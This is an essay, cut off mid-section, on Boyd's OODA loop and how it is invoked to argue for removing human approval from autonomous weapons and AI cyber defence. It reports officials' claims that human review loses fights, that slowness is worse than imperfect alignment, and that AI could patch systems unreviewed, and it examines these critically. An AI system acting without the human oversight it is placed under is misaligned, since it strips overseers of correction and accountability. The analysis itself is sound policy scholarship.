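# The OODA loop and human oversight of fast AI systems

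## Boyd's decision loop and what he said about speed

The OODA loop is a model of how people make decisions in a contest. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who died in 1997, developed the model, and its name stands for observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot, a platoon or a whole army keeps repeating these four activities because each action changes the situation. Soldiers used the model first, then lawyers and managers, and people now cite it in arguments about how closely anyone can supervise weapons and AI systems that work faster than they do.

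Suppose a crew is defending a town against drones. When radar picks up a drone, a computer identifies it, chooses an interceptor and requests permission to fire, all within a second. An operator then takes ten seconds to read the screen, check that the target is not a light aircraft, and press a button. That delay matters little against one drone, but if thirty arrive within a minute, the operator can approve only six launches, and nobody shoots at the other twenty-four. A commander might conclude that the operator should stop approving launches, and might cite the popular summary of Boyd, that the faster side wins. Whether Boyd's work supports that conclusion depends on what he meant by speed, which he spent some twenty years working out.

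### From air combat to a theory of conflict

Boyd flew 22 missions in F-86 jets during the last months of the Korean War and never fired his guns. He made his name as a teacher. According to Grant Hammond's introduction to *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), the collection of Boyd's briefings that Hammond edited, Boyd spent six years at the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School in Nevada. He had a standing $40 bet there that he could let any pilot start on his tail and beat him within 40 seconds, and he never lost it. At night he wrote the "Aerial Attack Study", the first manual of air combat between jets. The Air Force rejected it at first, but adopted it after pilots had passed copies from squadron to squadron.

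In the early 1960s Boyd and Thomas Christie, a civilian mathematician, found a way to compare fighters by numbers, which they called energy-manoeuvrability theory. Height and speed are both forms of energy, and a pilot can trade one for the other by diving or climbing. So the two men asked how fast an aircraft could add to its total store at a given speed and in a given turn. Chet Richards, a long-time associate of Boyd's, prints the formula in Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2017), a set of slides on his website:

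Ps = ((T − D) / W) × S

T is thrust, D is drag, W is weight and S is speed. The result, Ps, is how fast the aircraft could climb if the pilot used all the spare thrust to gain height. Suppose a 20,000-pound fighter flies at 800 feet per second with 15,000 pounds of thrust and 5,000 pounds of drag. The spare thrust is half the weight, so Ps is 400 feet per second. If the pilot pulls into a hard turn and drag rises to 17,000 pounds, Ps falls to minus 80, and the aircraft loses height or speed for as long as he holds the turn.

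Boyd ran such calculations for every American and Soviet fighter, using computer time he hid in dummy accounts, and found that each Soviet fighter could outmanoeuvre its American counterpart. The Air Force nearly court-martialled him for theft, then gave him two awards. He took the method to the Pentagon, where he reworked the design of the F-15 and, without approval, began designing the lighter aircraft that became the F-16.

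Boyd retired in 1975 and stayed on as a consultant. In an August 1976 briefing, "New Conception for Air-to-Air Combat", he shifted his focus from energy to time. He wanted a fighter that could lose energy as quickly as it gained it, and he called these abrupt changes "fast transients". One example, the buttonhook, lets a pilot with an attacker behind him turn so suddenly that the attacker flies past. The pilot may win by slowing down, if he does so before the attacker can follow.

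From there Boyd generalised to all conflict. He wrote that a side that wants to win should "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm" than its adversary or, better still, get inside the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action. He argued that the adversary would find such behaviour unpredictable and be unable to form a mental picture that fitted it. His examples were the German campaign in France in 1940, the F-86 against the MiG-15 over Korea, and an Israeli raid of 1976. This slide makes it reasonable to read Boyd as saying that the faster side wins.

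The next month he finished "Destruction and Creation", an essay of about 3,900 words in which he hardly mentioned war. He argued that people survive by forming mental concepts of the world and acting on them, so they have to keep changing the concepts as the world changes. In "destructive deduction" a person breaks existing concepts into their parts and forgets, for the moment, which part belonged to which concept. In "creative induction" the person looks for something that connects parts from different concepts and builds a new concept out of them. The person must be able to trace the new concept back to its parts without contradiction, and it must match what people observe.

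Boyd then argued that even a concept that passes both checks will eventually fail. People stop looking for alternatives and keep refining it, until more precise observations no longer fit. He used three results to argue that they cannot fix the concept from within. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logical system containing arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Werner Heisenberg showed that an observer cannot determine both the velocity and the position of a particle exactly. Boyd wrote this as ΔV × ΔQ ≥ h/m, meaning that the product of the two uncertainties is at least Planck's constant divided by the mass. Under the second law of thermodynamics, disorder grows in any closed system. None of these results is about pilots or armies, and Boyd himself pointed out that Heisenberg's limit matters only for very small masses, so they serve here as analogies. The practical claim can stand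 without them: a group that refines its picture of the world only by talking to itself will end up with an inaccurate one, and needs to look outside the group to build another.

"Patterns of Conflict", a briefing that Boyd began in 1976 and was still revising in 1986, supplied the history. He started by asking German tank commanders how they attacked, for the design of the A-10 ground-attack aircraft. Then he read military history backwards, from the Second World War to Sun Tzu, the Chinese strategist of about 400 BC. The talk grew from 90 minutes to more than four hours. Boyd sorted wars into three kinds. In attrition warfare, each side tries to destroy more than it loses. In manoeuvre conflict, one side uses ambiguity, deception and sudden moves to disorient the other. In moral conflict, one side uses fear and mistrust to break the bonds between the enemy's people. He thought that variety,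 rapidity, harmony and initiative recurred among the winners.

Boyd's "Organic Design for Command and Control" (1987) opens with American failures, among them the evacuation of Saigon and Desert I, the abandoned attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980. Boyd complained that the official response was to buy more sensors, computers and satellites and tie them into one giant system. He wanted commanders to put people with different skills through the same variety of situations until they understood events in similar ways and trusted each other, so that they could act together quickly with few orders. He took this idea partly from Hermann Balck, a German general, who held that trust between ranks gives an army "internal simplicity that permits rapid adaptability".

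Boyd's favourite commanders supervised in the same spirit. He quoted an account of Yeshayahu Gavish, an Israeli general in the war of June 1967, who flew by helicopter from unit to unit and listened in on his subordinates' radio traffic. Gavish once noticed that a lower headquarters was forming an entirely false impression of the battle, and he corrected it. Boyd concluded that direction should be plain to everyone, while assessment "should be invisible and should not interfere with operations". At the end of the briefing he proposed replacing "command and control" in its title with "appreciation and leadership".

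Boyd presented these ideas in briefings and never formally published them. Marine Corps University, in a foreword written 28 years after his death, calls it strange that a man whose ideas are now taught in war colleges and business schools wrote only one short piece. The briefings were conversations, and he changed them after nearly every one; Hammond has seen 19 versions of the main collection. On Slightly East of New's *John R. Boyd* page, Richards adds that Boyd kept revising well past the last dated copies, probably because he had lost his typist. Quotations from Boyd therefore come from one version of a text he kept changing, usually that of August 1987.

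### The four parts and the full diagram

A pilot observes when he sees a glint ahead and takes in information from his radar and wingman. He orients by making sense of what he has observed. He recognises the shape of the wing, remembers how that type of aircraft turns, and judges that the other pilot hasn't noticed him. He then decides on one course, such as a climb towards the sun, and acts by pulling the stick. The climb changes what both pilots see, so he has to observe again.

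Most people know the loop as a circle of four arrows, but according to Hammond, Boyd never drew that circle, and Hammond thinks it grossly oversimplifies the idea. Richards recalls in Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* that Boyd talked of "operating inside" the loop from the mid-1970s at the latest without writing down what the loop was, and that as late as 1989 he still described it as a straight sequence. Boyd's own drawing dates from 28 June 1995 and is part of "The Essence of Winning and Losing", a four-slide briefing. The 2018 edition omits part of the drawing, but Air University's *Errata* include all of it.

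In Boyd's diagram, observation is on the left. Three things flow into it: outside information, unfolding circumstances, and the effects of one's own interaction with the environment. An arrow marked "feed forward" leads to orientation, the largest part. Orientation contains five elements, each connected to all the others: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information, and "analyses/synthesis", the breaking down and building up of ideas that "Destruction and Creation" describes. More feed-forward arrows lead to decision and then to action. Feedback runs from both of these to observation, so a person learns from making a decision as well as from acting on it.

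Boyd labelled the decision box "hypothesis" and the action box "test". The words come from his 1992 briefing "Conceptual Spiral", which describes science as a self-correcting process of observation, hypothesis and test. In this view, a decision is a guess about what will happen, and the action shows whether the guess was right.

Two further arrows start at orientation, both labelled "implicit guidance and control". One runs back to observation, because what people already believe guides where they look and what they notice. The other runs straight to action and bypasses the decision box. Trained actors behave this way most of the time. An experienced driver who sees brake lights ahead has a foot on the pedal before deciding to brake. In his notes to the drawing, Boyd called the source of such behaviour "an implicit repertoire of psycho-physical skills", which people owe to heredity, culture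 and experience. The repertoire covers situations like those a person has met before. For unfamiliar ones, he wrote, people need analysis and synthesis to develop a new repertoire, and they find out whether it works through the slower route of hypothesis and test.

The fastest path through Boyd's diagram leaves out a step, which is safe only when the orientation is good. In 1987 he had called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Its effect on observation makes it a risk as well as a strength. A pilot who has mistaken an aircraft for a friendly one acts quickly and smoothly on the mistake, and he also looks less hard for the signs that would correct it. Going round the loop faster does not help him, at least until something happens that he cannot fit into his picture of the situation.

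### What "getting inside the loop" meant

Boyd described success in conflict as getting inside the opponent's loop, which means changing the situation before the opponent has finished responding to it. His response then fits a situation that no longer exists. His next observation confuses him, so he takes longer to make sense of it, and by the time he acts the situation has changed again.

On a slide in "Patterns of Conflict", Boyd described the method as "compress own time and stretch-out adversary time". Only the ratio of the two times matters here. If both sides need ten seconds for a pass through the loop, one side can gain a two-to-one advantage either by halving its own time or by doubling the enemy's. Most of Boyd's advice is about slowing the enemy. He recommended ambiguity, deception, novelty, feints that tie up the enemy's attention, and attacks on the connections that let an enemy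 act as one body. He listed speed last when he summed up how to get inside an adversary's loop as being "more subtle, more indistinct, more irregular, and quicker".

Boyd also thought of tempo as something to vary. Tempo here means how fast one side changes the situation relative to how fast the other can make sense of it. An enemy can learn a steady rhythm, even a fast one. Hammond explains that Boyd's "rapidity" includes knowing when to slow down, and reports that many people credit the American victory over Iraq in 1991 to commanders who sped up and slowed down to keep the Iraqis confused.

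The effects Boyd wanted to produce in an opponent were mental: uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic, and chaos. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, argues that Boyd deliberately ordered the list from the mildest effect to outright collapse, and that a commander who understands the progression can drive an enemy further along it. Whether or not Boyd intended that order, every item describes the state of the opponent's orientation, which timing can't measure.

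Boyd thought speed could also hurt the side that had it. In "Organic Design" he warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative "lead to confusion, disorder, and ultimately to chaos", meaning chaos on one's own side. He also warned that harmony without variety gives rigid uniformity, which an enemy can predict. In "Patterns" he made the related point that units with too much technical and organisational machinery get caught up in their own internal workings and cannot adapt to what is happening outside. On the same slide he described fighting as flowing action and counteraction, in contrast to a "discrete move/countermove game". This description is hard to reconcile with any account in which two sides take turns and the one with the quicker turns gains the advantage.

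Some decision loops are long. Slightly East of New (2015) compares them to a chess game, in which each player manoeuvres for the centre of the board and has to account for the other's replies. A grandmaster beats a novice quickly but takes longer against an equal who knows the famous games move for move. The grandmaster may think equally fast in both games, and the difference lies in how well the opponent understands the position.

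Boyd still wanted to be quicker than the enemy. In "Organic Design" he collected sayings in favor of speed, such as the German general Günther Blumentritt's "each minute ahead of the enemy is an advantage" and Napoleon's remark that he might lose a battle but would never lose a minute. He held that quickness comes from good orientation and shared understanding, and that it helps by ruining the enemy's orientation and understanding.

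### How the Marine Corps put it

The US Marine Corps was the most receptive to Boyd's ideas. In Hammond's judgement, Boyd, General Al Gray and Colonel Mike Wyly were largely responsible for its adoption of manoeuvre warfare. Boyd, a retired Air Force colonel, taught the subject to every new Marine officer for five years. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting*, a short manual that the Corps expects its officers to absorb, sets out the doctrine and describes Boyd's loop in an endnote on tempo. According to the note, each side observes, orients by making "an estimate of the situation", decides and acts. The action creates a new situation, so the cycle begins again. The side that consistently completes the cycle faster "gains an advantage that increases with each cycle", while the enemy's reactions become slower by comparison until events overcome him.

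Kratman, in *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, traces the wording to an endnote in the earlier edition of the manual, and the Corps kept that endnote in the present edition. It is presumably the only statement of Boyd's theory that many officers read. Brown, a Marine major writing for other Marines in *Opening the Loop*, remarked that most of them connect Boyd with the loop but few know the history and philosophy behind it.

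The endnote fairly summarizes the 1976 slide about tempo and rhythm, but it differs from Boyd's account in two ways. It reduces orientation, which for Boyd was everything a person brings to the situation, to an estimate, one of four tasks that each take some of the time. Anyone who pictures the loop this way will naturally look for ways to shorten each task, including orientation. The endnote also omits the implicit route from orientation to action, although the Marine Corps knew of the idea and credits Boyd, in another note, with introducing implicit communication as a tool of command.

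The other change concerns the advantage that "increases with each cycle". Suppose one side always needs four seconds for a pass and the other always needs ten. Each time the slower side acts, the faster side has changed the situation two or three times since the slower side last looked. That handicap is serious, but it is the same on the hundredth pass as on the first. For it to grow, the slower side has to get slower or its picture of events has to get worse, and a difference in cycle time alone causes neither. Boyd's explanation was that mismatches pile up and confuse the opponent, and the confusion slows him down. The endnote gives only the result, so a reader could easily conclude that a shorter cycle produces a growing advantage by itself.

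Some Marine readings of Boyd go beyond speed. The Marine Corps Association's *Let Boyd Speak* describes the model's aim as operating inside the enemy's time scale "at a faster tempo than the enemy can", but it also discusses ambiguity and the disorder that ambiguity causes. Critics of Boyd complain instead that the loop is too general to prove anything about speed.

### In, on and out of the loop

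People who write about automation use "loop" in three stock phrases, where it means the machine's own cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, not Boyd's decision loop.

A human is in the loop if a person must approve each action before it happens. The drone-defence crew works this way, because no interceptor launches until the operator presses the button. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The crew would work this way if the computer launched interceptors on its own while the operator watched and could press a stop switch. A human is out of the loop if nobody can step in before the system's action takes effect. This can happen even with a stop switch. If the interceptor reaches its target four seconds after launch and the operator needs ten seconds to read the screen, the operator is out of the loop for that shot, even if the crew's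 written procedure says otherwise.

Boyd's loop covers a whole side in a contest. For the town under attack, it includes the radar, the computer, the operator, the commander who chose the settings, and what these people learned in training. A person can therefore be outside the machine's cycle and still be very much part of the side's OODA loop. Before automation, for example, Gavish approved hardly any of his subordinates' individual actions, yet he noticed when one headquarters misunderstood the battle.

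The case for removing the operator, which can be called the tempo argument, depends on joining the two loops. Its supporters start from the Marine Corps' statement that the side with the shorter cycle time wins, where cycle time is the time one full pass takes from observing to acting. They infer that the operator should be removed because approving each launch lengthens the cycle. In the drone example, approval does lengthen the cycle, because the machine needs one second and the operator ten. However, the operator spends most of those ten seconds judging whether the blip on the screen is a drone, which is orientation, the part of the loop that Boyd ranked above the rest. Boyd died without saying what a commander should do when the computer makes that judgment better than the operator.

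## The case for taking people out of the loop

Set out step by step, the tempo argument for removing the drone-defence operator goes like this:

1. In a contest, the side with the shorter cycle wins.
2. Machines run a shorter cycle than people do.
3. A person who must approve each action lengthens the cycle.
4. Rivals will not wait, and will let their own machines act without approval.
5. So the person must go.

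The first three statements are claims of fact that anyone could test with enough timed trials. The fourth is too, but it predicts what other governments will choose, so nobody can fully check it before a war. The fifth is a choice, and it follows from the others only if the commander also thinks that losing time does more harm than the mistakes the operator would have caught.

The argument for taking people out of the loop gets stronger as computers get faster. The town's computer takes one second and its operator ten, so a launch takes eleven. A rival with the same computer and no operator is eleven times as fast. If both sides get computers ten times as fast, the town needs 10.1 seconds and the rival 0.1, so the rival is about a hundred times as fast. The better computer saves the town only 0.9 seconds. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, calls this a ceiling,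 because AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the cycle runs at human speed as long as a person decides.

That account places the person only at the decision step, but most of the drone operator's delay comes from orientation. An operator who accepted the computer's identification without checking it could press the button in about a second, so the case for removing the operator depends on how valuable the check is.

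### Frank Kendall in 2023 and 2026

Frank Kendall, the civilian head of the US Air Force from 2021 to 2025, made the argument bluntly on 2 December 2023 at a conference of defence officials and company executives. According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*, he named time as the critical parameter on the battlefield and said, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." He added that people could supervise and watch, "but if you try to intervene you are going to lose". The second remark extends the argument to people on the loop, who supervise a system and can step in. If stepping in means losing, they are effectively out of the loop during a fight.

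Kendall, a former human rights lawyer, did not think speed excused anyone from the laws of war. He said that since courts enforce laws against people, not machines, the task was to work out whom to hold responsible for what the AI does. Seven months later, in Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024), he had still not decided whether that should be the user, the designer, the tester or the chain of command.

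In the same interview he defended the claim that rivals will not wait. Adversaries "won't be bothered by this at all", he said, and the harder the fighting gets, the more they will relax their constraints. His point about hard fighting assumes only that a side under pressure will drop a rule that is making it lose the battle, and does not depend on China having a plan today to remove its operators. But the same reasoning applies to American commanders, and it makes any side's promise to keep a person in the loop less believable.

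By July 2026 Kendall had added a condition. Military Times reports that he told a round table at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, commanders should "let the AI do it", but added, "you got to be confident of that." He wanted AI to outperform a person at their best, not just one who was tired or frightened. His example was a rifleman on an army range choosing which pop-up targets to shoot, a task at which he expected AI to be perfect.

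This argument depends on how well a computer tells soldiers from civilians, not on how fast it is. Even a slow computer would meet Kendall's condition if it did this better than any rifleman. In his 2023 version, Kendall told commanders that the operator takes time but gave them no way to know when that time was wasted. The condition fills that gap, but it is hard to meet. On a range, the instructors know which targets the rifleman should have shot. After a battle, investigators often can't establish who was a combatant, so they can't easily score the machine or the person.

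### Speed of adoption and speed of decision

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, made speed official policy on 9 January 2026 in an AI strategy for his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", he told officials to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables" and to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment here means how well an AI system does what people intend. The tempo argument needs this value judgement, and Hegseth applies it to the whole department.

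Most of the memo is about how soon the military adopts new AI, and much less is about how fast a unit decides in combat. Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly board with the power to waive any requirement not set by law. One of the memo's seven lead projects is to build AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. All seven projects must report their "operational cycle-time" every month. The memo does not address whether a person should approve a strike.

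A military can be quick to adopt new technology and slow to fire, or the reverse. An army could adopt a targeting program within a month of its release and still let an officer take an hour over each strike. The US Navy has had a gun since 1980 that can choose its targets and fire faster than any sailor. If the race with China is a race to adopt, a drone operator who approves launches does not slow it, because the approvals do not delay buying the next computer.

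Fast adoption can weaken the case for removing the operator. To meet Kendall's condition, a military has to show that the machine decides better, and that takes testing. Hegseth's memo lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". If units receive each new model within 30 days of its release, testers have at most 30 days to learn how it behaves before soldiers rely on it.

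Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, announced on 30 September 2026, is also mostly about adoption. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is to start work by October 2027, and that its mission is to work with industry to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers.

Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command, which ran the 2026 air campaign against Iran. He said on 11 March that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Of all these statements, his comes closest to Boyd's idea of getting inside the opponent's loop. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted messages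 into one picture, and suggests which unit should strike a target and with what. The Pentagon's AI chief said that commanders had previously consulted eight or nine separate systems.

Maven shortens the cycle by gathering and comparing information for commanders, but officers still approve the strikes. Cooper therefore accepts that the faster side wins but does not conclude that people must be taken out of the loop. This position may be hard to maintain, because once the computer has removed every other delay, only the approval is left. Klare reports that many analysts already worry about how little time officers get to review each target.

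### The precedent of missile defence

Navies and air-defence units gave some firing decisions to machines decades ago. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the department's policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, describes the US Navy's Phalanx gun in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). A sailor normally controls the gun, but if more missiles or aircraft approach than the sailor can track, the sailor switches it to an automatic mode in which it engages them by itself. American ships have used it in the Red Sea against missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Two larger missile-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, also have fully automated modes because, according to Breaking Defense, some threats are "too fast or numerous" for people to answer in time.

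Fast threats and numerous threats cause different problems. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres a second towards a gun with a range of 1,500 metres. The gun has five seconds to engage it, so an operator who needs ten seconds to approve a shot is too slow. This is a problem of latency, the delay between an event and the response to it. An operator facing thirty slow drones has time to judge any one of them but not all of them, which is a problem of throughput, the number of cases a crew can handle in a given time. A commander can raise throughput by adding operators, but this does not make each operator read the screen faster.

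Missile defence is the strongest case for the tempo argument because it relies on few of the argument's premises. The ship must shoot the missile down before it hits, whatever rivals do and whichever side has the shorter decision cycle on average. Deciding whether to fire is also fairly easy, since a sailor has already judged that the ship is under attack, and few harmless objects fly straight at a warship during an attack.

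Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the more easily an autonomous weapon can work without weakening human accountability. He finds it easier to imagine proving such a weapon against ships and planes than against people, because somebody has to judge which people are combatants. Even air defence is not always clean, since Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. The air defence precedent supports automatic fire at recognisable targets when time is short. It is a much weaker argument for a drone that searches a city for people to attack, because the attacker usually chooses when to strike.

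### Directive 3000.09

According to Horowitz, the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, and his office left it out of the 2023 text on purpose. Breaking Defense reports that the department's policy has never required a human in the loop, though senior US officers sometimes say it does. The directive, first issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it does not ban any weapon of that kind.

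The directive does require that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz takes this to mean that an informed person decides before the force is used, and that this decision may cover a whole mission. In his example, a commander authorises an attack and an operator launches a missile out of radio contact. Guided by its software, the missile then finds and hits an enemy aircraft, and nobody can call it back. This satisfies the directive, even though no human is in the loop after launch. Horowitz would drop the terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop" because they suggest continuous supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles lack. The exception is nuclear weapons, for which a 2022 policy review promised a human in the loop.

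The directive works mainly through testing and review. The Department of War's summary of the 2023 text says that a weapon must have proved reliable under realistic conditions. Some autonomous weapons also need two extra reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before use in the field. Non-lethal systems and those that defend ships and bases, such as the Phalanx, are exempt from these extra reviews.

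Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version explains what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who determines it. The objection is fair, and it means Kendall and his critics could both claim to comply. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points to another weakness, which is that people still do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

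On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that he also ordered a review every year to keep pace with AI. That month Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would protect troops and allies if a new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. DefenseScoop (2026), which obtained the letter, described insiders hurrying to meet the deadline. A Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a fierce debate in Washington over whether the government has adequate safeguards for using AI in bombing. Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 text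 required a person to approve each shot, so a rewrite cannot remove that requirement, but it can weaken the tests, the senior reviews and the phrase about human judgment.

### Cyber attack and defence

The tempo argument also applies to civilian cybersecurity. When somebody publishes a software flaw, attackers race to write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in, while defenders race to install a patch. The Cipher Brief's contributor relies on the Zero Day Clock, a tracker kept by a coalition of security researchers, which follows the average time from publication to the first observed exploit. The average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. It is projected to reach one minute in 2028. The average can include only flaws that somebody exploited, so it measures how fast attackers move when they do attack and is a poor guide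 to the typical flaw.

AI can now both exploit software flaws and patch them. Anthropic describes a preview of its model Mythos as able to find unknown flaws and exploit them with little or no human input. Other AI tools find a flaw, write the patch and send it to a person for review. Suppose attackers need an hour to exploit a flaw and the reviewer takes four hours to approve the patch. The network is then exposed for three hours, which the tool could have prevented by installing the patch itself. Human review also limits how many flaws can be fixed. Anthropic reported early in 2026 that its model Claude had found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software. At twenty minutes a patch, one reviewer would need over four working weeks to check patches for 500 of them.

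Criminals don't wait for human approval before each break-in, so the case for automating cyber defence doesn't depend on predicting whether rivals will wait. The contributor also considers cyber defence an easier case than weapons because mistakes put fewer lives directly at risk, but would still treat actions differently depending on whether people can reverse them and how far their effects can spread. A company might let an AI patch one isolated machine without human approval but want someone to check before it changes every computer in a hospital.

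The contributor also doubts that reviewers do much, because a reviewer adds little without redoing the AI's work, and redoing it leaves little reason to use the AI. The contributor's example of review that adds delay but no safety is Microsoft's "digital escorts". ProPublica reported in 2025 that engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems by having less skilled American staff enter the changes for them, often without understanding them.

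The dilemma is overstated as a general rule, because checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. The contributor accepts that in some work reviewers still catch errors, including obvious ones that the AI missed, and does not call for removing people everywhere. Where a reviewer cannot properly check the machine, organisations should slow or narrow the system until the reviewer can, or admit that the machine is deciding and build their controls around that.

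### Commanders who would keep the person

General David Allvin, the Air Force's top officer, spoke at the same conference in December 2023 and agreed with Kendall that "the changing character of war is speed". But he wanted algorithms to handle the data so that analysts could "do what only humans can do", which was to make the decision.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in May 2026 that there would "always be a human in the loop" when his forces deliver violence. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026), he argued that whoever decides to use lethal force must be confident that it will stay within the law of armed conflict, and that machines "can't be held accountable". He also doubted that any algorithm could model the rare, unforeseen events of war. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield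 AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) contrasted his remarks with Hegseth's push for faster adoption. In the version SecurityWeek reprinted, an unnamed Pentagon official replied that the department wanted tools to help troops identify targets more quickly and so speed up strikes.

Bradley's position is less absolute than his slogan. He told the same audience that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, if people were confident it would strike only where they intended. *AI in special operations will always have 'a human in the loop'* (White and Schogol, 2026) reports that he compared the commander to someone with a sling, who had to trust that the stone would hit its target. The slinger decides before releasing the stone and has no control over it afterwards. Horowitz calls that human judgment and would not call it a human in the loop. If Bradley means the same thing,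 he could accept a missile that nobody can recall after launch.

Bradley and Kendall also agree that nobody can punish a machine, but they disagree about what follows, and measuring how quickly operators react cannot settle the matter. Bradley concludes that a person must make the decision to kill, while Kendall thinks the law must hold someone else responsible for it, perhaps the designer, the tester or the commander who sent the weapon out.

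## The case that the loop is too vague to settle the question

The tempo argument starts from the claim that the side with the shorter cycle wins. Most people who argue over the drone operator take this claim for granted, but several writers, many of them soldiers, reject it. They object that armies don't work in cycles, that nobody can time the cycles, that no battle could prove the claim wrong, and that Boyd never made it. Boyd's defenders have answered all of these objections, but some of their answers weaken the tempo argument more than the objections do.

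### Armies that react faster than their loops

*Boyd's OODA Loop* (Richards, 2020) quotes an argument against the loop by Jim Storr, a British officer. Storr allowed a division, a formation of ten thousand soldiers or more, at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 hours to carry it out. If the division had to finish acting before it observed again, one pass through the loop would take at least 36 hours. But divisions reacted far faster than that in the Gulf War and other recent operations. Storr concluded that armies observe, orient and act all the time and make decisions only occasionally. He wrote that "there is no OODA loop" and called the idea of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle "deeply flawed".

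His numbers show that the activities overlap. If a division's scouts report every hour and the commander changes the orders whenever a report makes that necessary, the division can respond to a surprise within an hour or two, although each operation still takes 36 hours from the first plan to the last shot. The same happens on a smaller scale in the drone-defence crew. One launch takes eleven seconds, but if the computer identifies the next drone while the operator is still reading about the current one, the crew can launch every ten seconds.

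Storr also denied that the loop fits fighter pilots. Their biographies, he wrote in *The Human Face of War*, "show almost no trace of iterative behaviour in combat". In his view, an ace grasps the situation largely by intuition, then decides and acts at once. Beakley replied in *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop*, drawing on his own experience of combat flying. He argued that a trained pilot brings nearly all of his orientation into the air with him and completes it when he sees the enemy, so observing, orienting, deciding and acting happen almost together.

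The loop's stages become distinct when the aircraft are badly matched. Beakley's example is a pilot hunting missile sites in an A-7, an attack aircraft, when a much more agile MiG-21 comes at him from below. He has to roll violently so that the two aircraft end up pointing in opposite directions, and he wants to come out of the roll heading for the sea, where rescuers might reach him if he ejects. But if he runs, he leaves the bombers he is protecting open to missiles. He has to take stock of all this and choose what to do.

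Beakley is less convincing when he adds that it doesn't matter if the process is too quick to observe. If it can't be observed, the aces' victories can't support the loop any more than their biographies can undermine it. Beakley also traces the loop to the Korean War, which Boyd denied. Brown's *Opportunity Lost* (2021) reproduces a note Boyd wrote in the margin of a critic's paper in the 1980s, saying that the loop came from flight tests of two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and YF-17. If so, the aces' biographies bear on one of Boyd's illustrations of the loop but not on where the idea came from.

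In *Critique, Explore, Compare, and Adapt (CECA)*, a paper from the Canadian defence department's research agency, Bryant (2003) called the loop outdated as a model of human thought. Bryant argued that people start with a goal and a picture of how events should go, and that this picture directs where they look. The loop instead has people observe first and then work out what they have seen.

Bryant's replacement therefore starts from the plan. Suppose the commander of the town's defences has planned for drones from the north. She first asks which of her assumptions would ruin the plan if it were false, then sends observers to check the southern approach while the radar crew watches for anything else. She compares what they find with what the plan led her to expect. If the two differ, she can ignore the difference, change her methods or change her goal. Boyd's last diagram already has an arrow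 from orientation back to observation, so Bryant's complaint about perception applies mainly to the four-step circle. Bryant's addition is the deliberate search for evidence that the plan is wrong.

Boyd's defenders usually reply that the critics have attacked the wrong version of the loop. Armed Forces Journal's *Looped back in* (2011) made this reply to two retired colonels who wanted to abandon the loop. Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* accepts that the criticisms would be justified if the short version were the only one. Richards states that Boyd never described the loop as a sequence in his presentations, but concedes a page later that Boyd did so informally while briefing. Storr's criticism therefore applies to something Boyd did teach.

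The defence that the loop is not a sequence of steps also creates a problem for anyone who wants to remove the operator. Adding one second for the computer to ten for the operator assumes such a sequence. The assumption holds for a single launch, because the interceptor can't fire until the operator presses the button. It fails for a division, so nobody can work out how much human approval slows a whole army by adding up the delays.

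### Where a cycle starts and ends

Two people with stopwatches could agree on how fast the drone-defence crew works, since both would start when the radar picks up a drone and stop when the interceptor launches. They would have trouble timing the commander, because her cycle might start with the first raid or with a report a month earlier that the enemy was buying drones. It might end when she orders new guns or when the guns first hit something.

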